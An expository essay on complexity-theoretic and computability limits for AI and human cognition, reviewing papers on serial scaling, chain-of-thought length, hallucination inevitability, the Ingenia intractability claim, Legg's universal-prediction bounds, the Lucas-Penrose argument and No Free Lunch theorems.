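In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) define a problem as inherently serial if it lies outside the complexity class NC, which they call TC. They hypothesize that many important machine learning tasks, such as reasoning, planning and predicting physical systems, are inherently serial. If so, more processors or wider networks would not be enough, and progress would require more consecutive steps.

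Their simplest example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour was 1, unless it and both its neighbours were 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, and researchers have proved that predicting a cell many steps ahead is P-complete.

A process that unfolds step by step can still have a shortcut. Under a similar rule, Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. After 1,024 steps, its value depends only on the starting values of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right, so it can be computed without the steps in between. Even if the conjecture is true, each problem therefore needs its own proof that it is inherently serial.

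Such a proof exists for physical prediction. Billiard balls and walls can be arranged to carry out any computation, so a general method for predicting where the balls will be must be able to predict the result of any computation. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may explain some errors in generated video. If a model keeps track of a ball that has rolled behind a screen, the next frame takes little computation. If it has lost track, it has to recompute the ball's motion from the last frame in which the ball was visible.

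The argument is weaker for mathematics questions. Liu and colleagues observe that solving a school word problem resembles evaluating a circuit of arithmetic operations, which is P-complete. But P-completeness applies to a family of ever larger problems, and real school problems have only a few steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be serial in general even when most cases that occur in practice can be solved in parallel, and that approximate answers may be easier to find in parallel.

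For some decisions, however, approximation doesn't help. Liu and colleagues constructed a game in which an agent sees two circuits and commits to one by selecting a gate from it, after which it can select more gates from the same circuit. If every gate it selected outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest gate it selected. Otherwise it gets nothing. One of the circuits is a simple chain of known depth. If the agent plays against chains of depth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all at the same time, the depth at which it starts to prefer the chain is an estimate of the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 in the other circuit. An older theorem shows that estimating this depth to within any constant factor is P-complete. So if P and NC differ, no agent that decides in a polylogarithmic number of rounds (one bounded by a power of log n) can guarantee even 1 percent of the best reward in every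 such game.

This argument does not depend on how the agent works inside, but it leaves the agent some options. An agent can simulate the game step by step before it acts, or accept rare but very bad results. It may also have found a good policy through a long period of serial learning and stored it in a form that runs quickly.

### Steps that add no depth

Taking more steps does not always let a model solve harder problems. Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model built on a constant-depth network cannot solve any problem outside TC⁰, however many steps it takes.

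The proof starts from a known bound on the difference between the model's output distribution and the correct one after T steps:

$$\text{error} \le c\left(\frac{d}{T}(\log T)^3 + \varepsilon\sqrt{\log T}\right).$$

Here c is a constant, d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the output can vary, and ε measures how far the network's denoising is from perfect. If d stays the same for longer inputs and ε is small enough, some fixed T keeps the error below one half for every input length. A fixed number of passes through a constant-depth network has constant depth. The model may use random numbers, but a circuit can run many copies with different random numbers and take a majority vote. For each input length, some choice of random numbers makes the vote correct on every input, and the circuit can have that choice built in.

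The extra steps only bring the model closer to an output distribution that it nearly reaches after a fixed number of steps. Experiments that Liu and colleagues cite are consistent with this. One image generator stopped improving at about 300 steps, and a language model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024. The theorem doesn't cover outputs whose complexity grows with the input, or networks that denoise badly. A network that didn't denoise and instead used the steps as working memory could in principle run any program.

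A recurrent network's depth grows with the length of its input, because it reads one token at a time and updates an internal state after each. A recurrent network with 96 layers takes 96n consecutive steps to read n tokens, while a transformer with 96 layers takes 96. State-space models, a newer design, also update a state, but the main versions use a linear formula that lets a parallel machine skip ahead, much as with Rule 90, and they have the same depth limit as transformers.

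### Half a second of brain activity

A brain has tens of billions of neurons working in parallel, but each of them is slow. Suppose that a neuron takes between 5 and 10 milliseconds to collect its inputs, fire and pass a signal to the next neuron, which is a rough but reasonable figure for the cortex. A judgement that takes half a second then has room for

$$\frac{500\ \text{ms}}{10\ \text{ms}} = 50 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{500\ \text{ms}}{5\ \text{ms}} = 100$$

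consecutive steps. Loops between brain areas don't raise this number, because a signal that passes through the same neurons again takes just as long. A processor that runs at three billion cycles per second completes 1.5 billion cycles in the same half second.

On this estimate, a quick human judgement has about as many consecutive steps as one pass through a large transformer. The comparison is accurate only to an order of magnitude, since a transformer layer performs several operations in a row and a single neuron may too. In that time, neither the person nor the transformer can perform a thousand steps that each depend on the last. Either can succeed at a task that would normally require so many steps only if it has a shortcut or has stored the answer.

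Transformers and brains can both carry out more consecutive steps by taking longer. Liu and colleagues calculate that a transformer with 96 layers takes 3,145,728 consecutive steps to write 32,768 tokens. At 5 to 10 milliseconds per step, a brain would need between four and nine hours to carry out the same number. A person with pencil and paper is in a similar position to a model with a chain of thought, and the number of steps either can carry out depends on the time available.

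### One long chain or many short ones

A developer can use extra computation to generate one long chain of thought, or to generate many short ones and take their most common answer. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a task about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The graph has two identical pieces with no links between them. The model receives a shuffled list of links, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to determine which destination is in the same piece as the starting point.

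The first theorem concerns chains whose length doesn't grow with the graph. A transformer that writes such a chain can solve only problems in TC⁰. A majority vote over polynomially many chains adds only one layer of threshold gates, so it stays in TC⁰ too. If TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with logarithmic memory, as most theorists believe, there are graphs on which the vote does hardly better than chance. A single chain of polynomial length, however, is enough to search the graph systematically and find the answer.

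The theorem does not depend on P and NC being different, because this task is in NC. A parallel machine can find all pairs of points within two links of each other, then within four, then eight, covering a graph of 1,000 points in about ten doublings. A looped network could use the same method. The theorem therefore shows an advantage over short chains in models with a fixed number of layers, but does not extend to every parallel device.

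The "exponentially many" in the paper's subtitle comes from a second argument, about a simplified searcher that looks up the neighbours of one point at a time and can only look up points it has already seen. The graph is a series of junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other, and the searcher cannot tell them apart until it has followed one of them for some distance. A searcher with just enough steps for the shortest path has to guess correctly at every junction. After the first junction, it has to choose among three routes that look the same, because the route it didn't take from the previous junction also ends there. With 20 junctions, it therefore finds the path only about once in two billion attempts, and otherwise it can only guess the destination. If it may take somewhat more than twice as many steps, it can recover from wrong turns and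 will very probably succeed. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons to think that transformers search in this way, but acknowledge that they haven't proved it.

To test the idea, they trained small four-layer transformers on graphs of this kind with dead ends added. Some models learned from records of a search that follows one route as far as it goes and then tries another. On graphs with five junctions, these models always produced a valid chain. Models trained only on direct paths did so 11 percent of the time, and models trained only on shortest paths never did. A searcher choosing at random has three unexplored routes at the first junction and four at each later one, so it takes the shortest path with probability 1/3 × (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 768. It would need about 2,300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. On smaller graphs, the accuracy of models trained on shortest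 paths rose with the number of attempts, at about the predicted rate.

Further training on a model's own successful chains also made its chains longer. On graphs with three junctions, a model trained on direct paths improved from 21 to 92 percent after four rounds, and its chains became longer as it learned to recover from wrong turns.

Three existing reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on graphs with two junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues stopped the models' chains of thought at various lengths and forced an answer. The models stayed close to chance until they had written roughly a thousand tokens. Voting among up to 64 chains helped little below that length but became useful above it. The threshold depends partly on style, because the models used many of those tokens to describe their plan before they started on the graph. A model trained to be brief might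 need far fewer.

### Limits on total work

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that with enough additional time a computer can solve problems that it could not solve before. One such problem is to decide whether a program whose text is n characters long, when run on its own text, answers "no" within n² steps. No program can always decide this correctly within n² steps, because when given its own text it would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no". A computer can decide it in little more than n² steps, and well under n³, by running the given program for n² steps and checking the result. Dividing the work among processors doesn't reduce the total amount of work.

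This is a limit of the stronger kind, because every system within the time budget fails on the same problem. The limit does not depend on any conjecture. It also applies to a brain if a computer can simulate the brain with a moderate amount of computation. In that case, the time budget has to include the work of all the brain's neurons. But the problem in the proof is artificial, and nobody has proved such a bound for most practical problems.

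For these problems, theorists rely on another conjecture, that P and NP differ, which nearly all of them believe. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. If the conjecture is true, no computer can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* opens with Sudoku as an illustration, which is an awkward choice because Sudoku on ever larger grids is NP-hard. Liu and colleagues themselves note that for problems beyond P, the main obstacle is the exponential amount of work, not the order in which it must be done.

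The travelling salesperson problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips, but a method from the 1960s finds the shortest in roughly n²·2ⁿ steps, or about 400 million, which a laptop can do in seconds. For 60 cities, the same method takes about 4 × 10²¹ steps, which would last more than 100,000 years at a billion steps per second.

In practice, programs have found provably shortest trips through tens of thousands of cities. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and real maps are seldom among them. An approximate answer may also be good enough. If a direct journey is never longer than a detour, a fast algorithm guarantees a trip at most 50 percent longer than the shortest. Quantum computers could factor large numbers in polynomial time, which no known method for ordinary computers can do, but factoring is probably not NP-hard. For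 unstructured search, they reduce the number of trials to roughly its square root, from a trillion to about a million, but the square root of an exponential number is still exponential. Any intelligent system with suitable hardware could use these methods.

### The budget of a language model

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) used the time hierarchy theorem to argue that a language model cannot carry out a task that requires more operations than the model performs. They estimate that number at about N²·d for a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Their theorem states that if a prompt contains a task whose number of operations grows as n³ or faster, with n smaller than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".

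But N²·d is the amount of computation for one token of the answer. Sikka and Sikka describe each output token as the result of a calculation of this size, then compare the computation needed for the whole task with a single such calculation. A model that writes 10,000 tokens performs 10,000 of them. In a reply to yonkeltron's forum post on *Hallucination Stations*, hwayne compared the argument to claiming that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. Merrill and Sabharwal's result that transformers can solve every problem in P with polynomially many intermediate tokens also contradicts the theorem, at least for idealised transformers.

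One of the paper's own examples fails because the task takes fewer operations than the formula gives for a single token. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications. The prompt has to contain 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000, and with d = 4,096 the formula gives about 1.6 trillion operations. The formula is also far too low for short prompts, because it leaves out the multiplications by the model's weights. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations when a Llama model with three billion weights processed 17 tokens, but N²·d is less than a million in that case.

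Sikka and Sikka also conclude that one model cannot generally check another's work on such tasks, because checking takes at least as much work as solving. For many problems, however, checking takes less. To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, one can pick a random list of zeros and ones, multiply B by the list and A by the result, and compare this with C times the same list. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so 20 repetitions reduce the risk of missing it to about one in a million. For large matrices, this takes far less work than multiplying them again. Proving that a trip is the shortest possible can be much harder than checking its length, but Sikka and Sikka count every possible route. For their 20-city example, the method from the 1960s needs about 100 million times fewer steps.

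Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit. They argue that each step still has the same complexity, which repeats the original mistake. They also argue that these models can write far fewer tokens than some tasks would require. This is correct, but it applies to any system with a deadline. No computer or person can list all 2¹⁰⁰ strings of a hundred zeros and ones. Running out of time also doesn't force a system to state a falsehood, since it can leave the task unfinished or report that it couldn't finish.

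### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made a more ambitious argument about the computation needed to create an intelligent system. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, they claimed to have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has ideal conditions for learning from examples of human behaviour, and argued that even she could not succeed in a realistic amount of time.

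Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the formal version. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, and Ingenia can draw as many as she has time for from a distribution 𝒟. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

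B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those appropriate in situation s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as situations become longer, but no faster than one over some power of n. Ingenia therefore only has to do slightly better than chance.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which a 2022 theorem showed to be NP-hard. The input is a source of examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to determine which is true.

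Suppose Ingenia had an efficient method that worked for every distribution. She could apply it to the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A perfect program would exist if and only if the tested program clearly beat chance. Reliably detecting a margin of one percentage point takes tens of thousands of test examples, and smaller margins take more, but the number stays polynomial. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which most theorists believe is impossible.

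Guerzhoy accepts this reasoning for a method that must work for every distribution from which a program can efficiently draw samples. But human behaviour is a single, highly structured distribution. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the images they see have the regularities of natural scenes. A method could therefore learn from human behaviour even if it failed on the artificial distributions in the proof. He compares applying the proof to human behaviour to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type are NP-hard, although many individual puzzles have a form that makes them easy.

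The same proof would also show that computers cannot learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, though they have done so for years. It would even rule out learning to sort images into dark and bright ones. Language models are another counterexample, since they predict text written by people much better than chance.

Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem applies only to distributions that a program can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes very little. A program can easily produce examples whose labels come from a cryptographic function designed to look random, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything comparable. A defender of the theorem might answer that people can carry out such a function with pencil and paper. But the training data could then include their intermediate steps, or a program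 for the function, which might make the learning problem easy. If the behaviour depends on a secret key that the data omits, no other person could predict it either.

Van Rooij and colleagues idealised the conditions to make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so that its difficulty would be a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. The conditions do make it easier in some respects, but the requirement to handle every distribution makes it harder, so they don't support the conclusion. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch language studies, van Rooij put the claim more carefully in a talk, saying that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

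Children learn to behave like people within a few years, so if the theorem covered every way of learning human behaviour, it would cover theirs. Children may succeed because they are born with assumptions that suit the world they will grow up in, but the theorem does not rule out engineers building suitable assumptions into a machine. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved this impossible, not that engineers will find such assumptions.

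## Limits on anything that computes

An idealised computer with unlimited time and memory could solve every problem in NP, but some other problems are beyond any program even then. The best known is the halting problem. The proof that no program can solve it relies on diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Researchers and philosophers have since based arguments of varying quality on diagonalisation. Researchers have used it to argue that language models must hallucinate and that no short program can predict everything, and philosophers have used a theorem based on it to argue that minds are not machines.

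### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted this. A short program can check the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. Anyone who knew whether this program ever stops would know whether Goldbach was right. Running it may not answer the question, because a program that has run for a century might still stop at the next step.

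The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. It grew out of a paper that Alan Turing published in 1937. No program can solve it. To show this, we can number all possible programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, ordered by length and then alphabetically. Each program takes a whole number as its input. The table shows an invented example of what the first four programs might do.

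| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | **stops** | runs on | stops | stops |
| Program 1 | runs on | **runs on** | stops | runs on |
| Program 2 | stops | stops | **stops** | runs on |
| Program 3 | runs on | stops | runs on | **runs on** |
| Diagonal reversed | runs on | stops | runs on | stops |

The last row reverses each bold entry. It therefore differs from program 0 on input 0, from program 1 on input 1, and so on down the list. Since every program is on the list, no program behaves as the last row describes.

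Now suppose that somebody had written a program H that solves the halting problem. It would then be easy to write a program D that does the following with any input n:

1. D uses H to find out whether program n stops on input n.
2. If program n stops, D goes into an endless loop.
3. If program n runs forever, D stops.

The behavior described in the last row is impossible when D receives its own number, say 5,000. D would then stop if program 5,000 runs forever and run forever if program 5,000 stops, but program 5,000 is D. The only assumption was that H exists, so H cannot exist.

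The proof does not depend on how H works. It applies to a neural network of any design, with a chain of thought of any length, provided that some program could do what the network does. A programmer could repair a program with only finitely many errors by adding a list of exceptions, so every program must fail on infinitely many cases. Although no program can get every case right, for each case there is some program that does. For a given program and input, the answer is either "stops" or "runs on", and a trivial program that always gives that answer is correct.

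The theorem does not strictly apply to a real computer, because a real computer's memory is finite. A program running on it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats forever. A larger computer could in principle detect the repetition. This is little help in practice, because a machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

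A more useful approach is to leave some cases open. A checker can run another program and report "halts" if the program stops, "never halts" if the checker finds a proof of that, and "unknown" otherwise. Its answers will never be wrong. Automatic tools of this kind can prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. The halting problem rules out a checker that answers every case correctly, but it doesn't make wrong answers unavoidable.

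Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a particular word. So no tool can check every possible AI system for a forbidden behaviour. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) found that most impossibility theorems about deduction share the diagonal argument, and concluded that they rule out only 100 percent guarantees. Even that conclusion is slightly too pessimistic for developers who can choose what to build, because Rice's theorem doesn't rule out writing a particular program together with a proof that it behaves well.

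### Must every model hallucinate?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, applied diagonalisation to language models. They imagine a "formal world" in which a function f assigns exactly one correct answer to every possible question. They define a language model as any program that always produces an answer in a finite number of steps. It can learn by any method from any number of questions paired with their correct answers. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one of the infinitely many possible questions wrong.

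Theorem 1 covers any collection of models that a program can list. Xu and colleagues place all current language models in such a collection because the models run in polynomial time. The proof puts every model at every stage of training in one list: model 0 untrained, model 1 untrained, model 0 after one example, and so on. Model 3 after two examples is entry 17. The proof then defines the correct answers as in the first theorem of Mohsin and colleagues, so entry 17 is wrong on question 17. Every model therefore gets some question wrong at every stage of its training.

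Theorem 2 raises the number of errors. The correct answer to question i must now differ from the outputs of all entries from 0 to i, so entry 17 is wrong on question 17 and every later question. This construction does what Mohsin and colleagues intended with their faulty one.

Theorem 3 applies the same reasoning to a single model. For any computable model, there is a computable f on which it errs infinitely often, however long it trains. Xu and colleagues infer that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its answers, because a model combined with a checking procedure is also a computable model.

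Theorem 4 gives a more concrete case, in which the model has to learn an ordering, such as a ranking of songs. Suppose the model has been given every comparison among the first ten songs and must predict which of two new songs ranks higher. Whatever it predicts, the proof defines the ranking the other way round, then repeats this with two more songs. A person given only those first comparisons would also have to guess, so the theorem depends as much on missing data as on computation.

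The order of "every" and "some" severely restricts what these theorems show. Theorem 3 has the form on the left below, while the halting problem has the form on the right:

$$\forall h\ \exists f:\ h \text{ errs on } f \qquad\qquad \exists f\ \forall h:\ h \text{ errs on } f$$

In a footnote, Xu and colleagues note that f differs from model to model. Each f is computable, so another model could answer every question correctly. In an appendix, they prove that for any collection of functions that a program can list, a single model can learn whichever one is true from finitely many examples. The model can go through the list and adopt the first function that agrees with all the examples so far. No example contradicts the true function, and the examples eventually rule out every wrong function listed before it.

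Theorem 3 therefore doesn't identify a fixed set of questions that defeats every model, and no computable f could. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that such a set exists if f is allowed to be uncomputable. They number all computable models, which is possible in principle although no program can produce the list, and define the correct answer to question i as the first string that none of the first i models outputs. Every model then errs infinitely often on the same set of questions and correct answers. As with the halting problem, no program can compute those answers. A more natural example, from Xu and colleagues' table of difficult problems, is determining whether a conclusion follows from given premises in first-order logic, the standard language of mathematical proof.

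Xu and colleagues wrongly infer that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world from the fact that the formal world is part of the real one. The theorem would apply to the questions people ask a particular model only if the true answers happened to contradict that model's outputs in the required pattern. Elsewhere they make the more careful claim that a model that answers unseen questions "will hallucinate in some formal world", which need not be ours. They also accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that Theorem 3 does not cover models that receive knowledge from outside, for example from a database. But the database has to contain information about the true answers. Adding a calculator only produces another computable system, for which there is another f.

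The experiments by Xu and colleagues do little to support their theorems. They asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to list all strings of a given length made of the letters a and b. No model succeeded at length 7, even with three attempts. Xu and colleagues connect this to the exponential growth in the number of strings as length increases. But the answer at length 7 has only 128 strings, or 896 characters, far fewer than the models could write, so exponential growth can't explain the failure.

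### Infinitely many errors that users seldom meet

Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. The infinitely many questions after the twentieth together come up about once in a million times. A model that got the first 20 right and all the others wrong would seem almost perfect.

Suzuki and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. They measure hallucination by the probability that a model gives an unacceptable answer to a randomly drawn question. They prove that a single training method can bring this probability below any chosen level, with any chosen degree of confidence, whatever the correct answers are and however users' questions are distributed. The theorem makes these assumptions about the data:

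- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the users' questions.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues note that the argument essentially still works if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable.
- There are enough examples. Given a limit on how often long questions occur, one can calculate a sufficient number in advance. Without it, some number is still sufficient, but nobody can say beforehand how large it is.

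The training method is to memorise every question with its answer. The model repeats the answer if the question comes up again and otherwise outputs nothing. This works because any question common enough to matter will eventually appear in the training data. In the example above, ten million training questions would almost certainly include all of the first 20. The method works even if no program can compute the correct answers, because the model only copies them, and whoever compiles the data has to find them.

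The amount of data needed can be enormous. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and in the worst case the training data must include a large share of them. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this exponential growth without assuming something about the language or the questions. They use the memorising model only for the proof and don't suggest building it.

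Their reply rebuts the claim that diagonalisation explains the hallucinations people encounter. They argue that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, including the computation it requires. But the theorem gives no reason to expect realistic training to make errors negligible, since users constantly ask questions that no training set contains. Even if errors are improbable, an attacker can search for the questions that a model gets wrong. For questions that users ask in good faith, statistical arguments about facts that rarely appear in the training data are much more informative about how often a model will err.

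### No short program predicts everything

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018; first published in 2006) applies diagonalisation to prediction. It covers endless sequences of zeros and ones that a program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. It has unlimited time, memory and data.

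A very short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros forever. But for every predictor there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction. For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and then repeats the previous digit is always wrong on 101010…, which most people would continue easily. A predictor that ‌guesses randomly can still be kept from doing better than a coin toss, because the sequence can always continue with the digit it is less likely to predict.

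The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its output. If the shortest version of the predictor p has K(p) bits, the sequence has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most K(p) + c, where c is the fixed length of those instructions. Now suppose that p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n. It cannot learn the sequence ω that defeats it, so ω must have a complexity greater than n. Therefore

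$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad K(p) > n - c .$$

A predictor that can learn everything up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

Legg also proved that little more than n bits are enough. His predictor contains one large number, the count of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many have each produced one digit more than the predictor has been given, then predicts the next digit from one that matches the sequence so far. For n = 1,000, the number takes up roughly 1,000 bits, which is nearly all of the predictor apart from a fixed part. No short program can compute this number, because otherwise the predictor could be short too.

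A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, or about two lines of text, so the theorem doesn't imply that a powerful predictor needs billions of weights. The obstacle is finding the right thousand bits, and Legg proved that mathematics can't be relied on for this. For a fixed n, a program can search through all possible proofs in some formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. When it finds a proof that a certain predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, it outputs that predictor and stops. This program is short because, apart from a fixed part, it contains only the number n, and even a million takes just 20 bits to write. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor, which must have a complexity of about n. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists in any consistent system, although such predictors do exist.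 Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, there are no such proofs once n exceeds around 1,000.

He concluded that no elegant theory could be used to build a very general predictor, and that beyond some point such predictors must be developed mainly by experiment. The conclusion extends to agents that pursue rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method AIXI relies on, have short definitions, but no program can carry them out.

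How much this should discourage anyone hoping for a short general theory of intelligence depends on what the theory has to cover. The sequences that require complex predictors take extraordinarily long to compute. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose generating program, from some point on, reaches the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps. Any process that produces digits at a steady rate satisfies this condition. After n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches the digits so far. After only 100 digits, this may take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, so the practical obstacle is running time. If the predictor also has a time limit, the diagonal argument applies again, because reversing a prediction takes hardly longer than making it.

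Even if the theorem holds, a short theory could explain how simple learners become complex predictors by absorbing information from their surroundings. The code that trains a language model, for example, is short compared with the trained weights, which contain information from an enormous amount of text. Legg's bound applies to the complexity of the predictor when it starts on a new sequence, including everything it has already learned elsewhere. It rules out a short program that could learn every sequence up to a high complexity from that sequence alone.

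### Are people exempt?

If a program could in principle reproduce what a brain does, all these theorems apply to people. For any human forecaster, there would then be a computable sequence that they predict no better than a coin toss would. In a paper he presented in 1959, the philosopher John Lucas used a theorem of Kurt Gödel to argue that no program could reproduce a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later used the same theorem to argue this too.

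Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose theorems a program can list, leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved. For systems that prove only truths, this follows from the halting problem. If such a system could prove, for every program and input, whether the program stops, then a program could search through the system's proofs until it found the answer. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Gödel's own proof constructs, for each system F, a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is true.

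Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, while a machine that reasons according to F cannot prove it. The mathematician therefore cannot be that machine, or any other. Penrose's version, which *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, quotes in summary, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
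2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. The system F′, which adds to F the assumption that she is F, must then be sound too.
3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove this sentence. But she has just established it from the assumption that she is F, so F does not capture all of her reasoning after all.

The first objection to Lucas listed in *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns consistency, and it also defeats step 2 of Penrose's version. The mathematician can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, she also has to know that F is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If she is such a system, she cannot prove that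 she is consistent either. She may feel sure that she is, but the logician Gottlob Frege felt sure of his axioms for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them.

She would also have to know which system she is. A formal description of everything a brain can do might be far too long for anyone to read, let alone check for consistency. A machine could then match her reasoning exactly without her being able to tell that it did. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed that something like Gödel's construction works on people too, with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this hardly shows that he is less intelligent than they are.

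Most scholars reject the argument, and *A Note on the Lucas Argument* dismisses it as a "thoroughly dead horse". Its failure does not prove that brains are computable, and Brcic and Yampolskiy explicitly assume that goal-achieving intelligent behaviour is computable. In a separate proposal, Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that quantum processes in the brain produce consciousness. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not exempt brains from the limits on computable systems, because a quantum computer can compute only what an ordinary computer could with more time. Penrose therefore needs new physics that no program can simulate. If he were right, the theorems about computable systems would not apply to people, but limits that come from having finite data still would.

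People also don't seem to have a special ability to tell which programs stop. Researchers spent decades trying to determine which Turing machines with five states and two symbols stop when started on a blank tape. They finished only in 2024, with extensive help from computers. For some machines with six states, the answer depends on unsolved mathematical problems.

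## Why no learner can do without prior assumptions

The halting problem limits only systems that a program could imitate. Learners face another limit that would apply even to a mind no program could imitate, because it depends only on what the data leave undetermined. The sun has risen every day so far, but that does not logically guarantee that it will rise tomorrow. A learner that goes beyond its data has to treat some possibilities as more credible than others from the start. Researchers call these prior assumptions its inductive bias. The No Free Lunch theorems express this old philosophical point mathematically.

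### Counting the possibilities

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses counting to prove a simple version of the claim that every learner needs prior assumptions. An unknown function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner has seen that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

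Each of the other 16 inputs can have any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the observations, or about 288 quintillion. Setting f(0) to 0 leaves 15 free inputs and therefore 19¹⁵ functions, about 15 quintillion. Setting f(0) to 1, or to any other value, leaves exactly as many. In general, if a function has n inputs and k possible values, and the learner has seen m inputs, then

$$k^{\,n-m}\ \text{functions fit the data, and}\quad k^{\,n-m-1}\ \text{of these give each possible value at any one unseen input.}$$

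Any prediction for f(0) is right for exactly one in 19 of the functions that fit, so averaged over those functions, every method does as well as a random guess. A learner that starts by giving every function the same probability still gives every value of f(0) the same probability after the three observations. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it covers neural networks, people and AIXI.

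Most people would guess 0, because the function f₁(x) = x fits the data. But so does

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

where numbers start again at 0 after 18, as on a clock with 19 hours, and f₂(0) is 9. Statistical learning theory recommends choosing from a small family of functions, because a small family is less likely to contain a function that fits by luck. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree at most 3 on these numbers. Nineteen of them fit the data, and each gives a different value at 0. There are only 361 straight lines, and f₁ is the only one that fits. But the functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b also make up a family of 361, and the only one of these that fits is f₂. This family looks contrived, but the theory itself gives no reason to prefer the straight lines.

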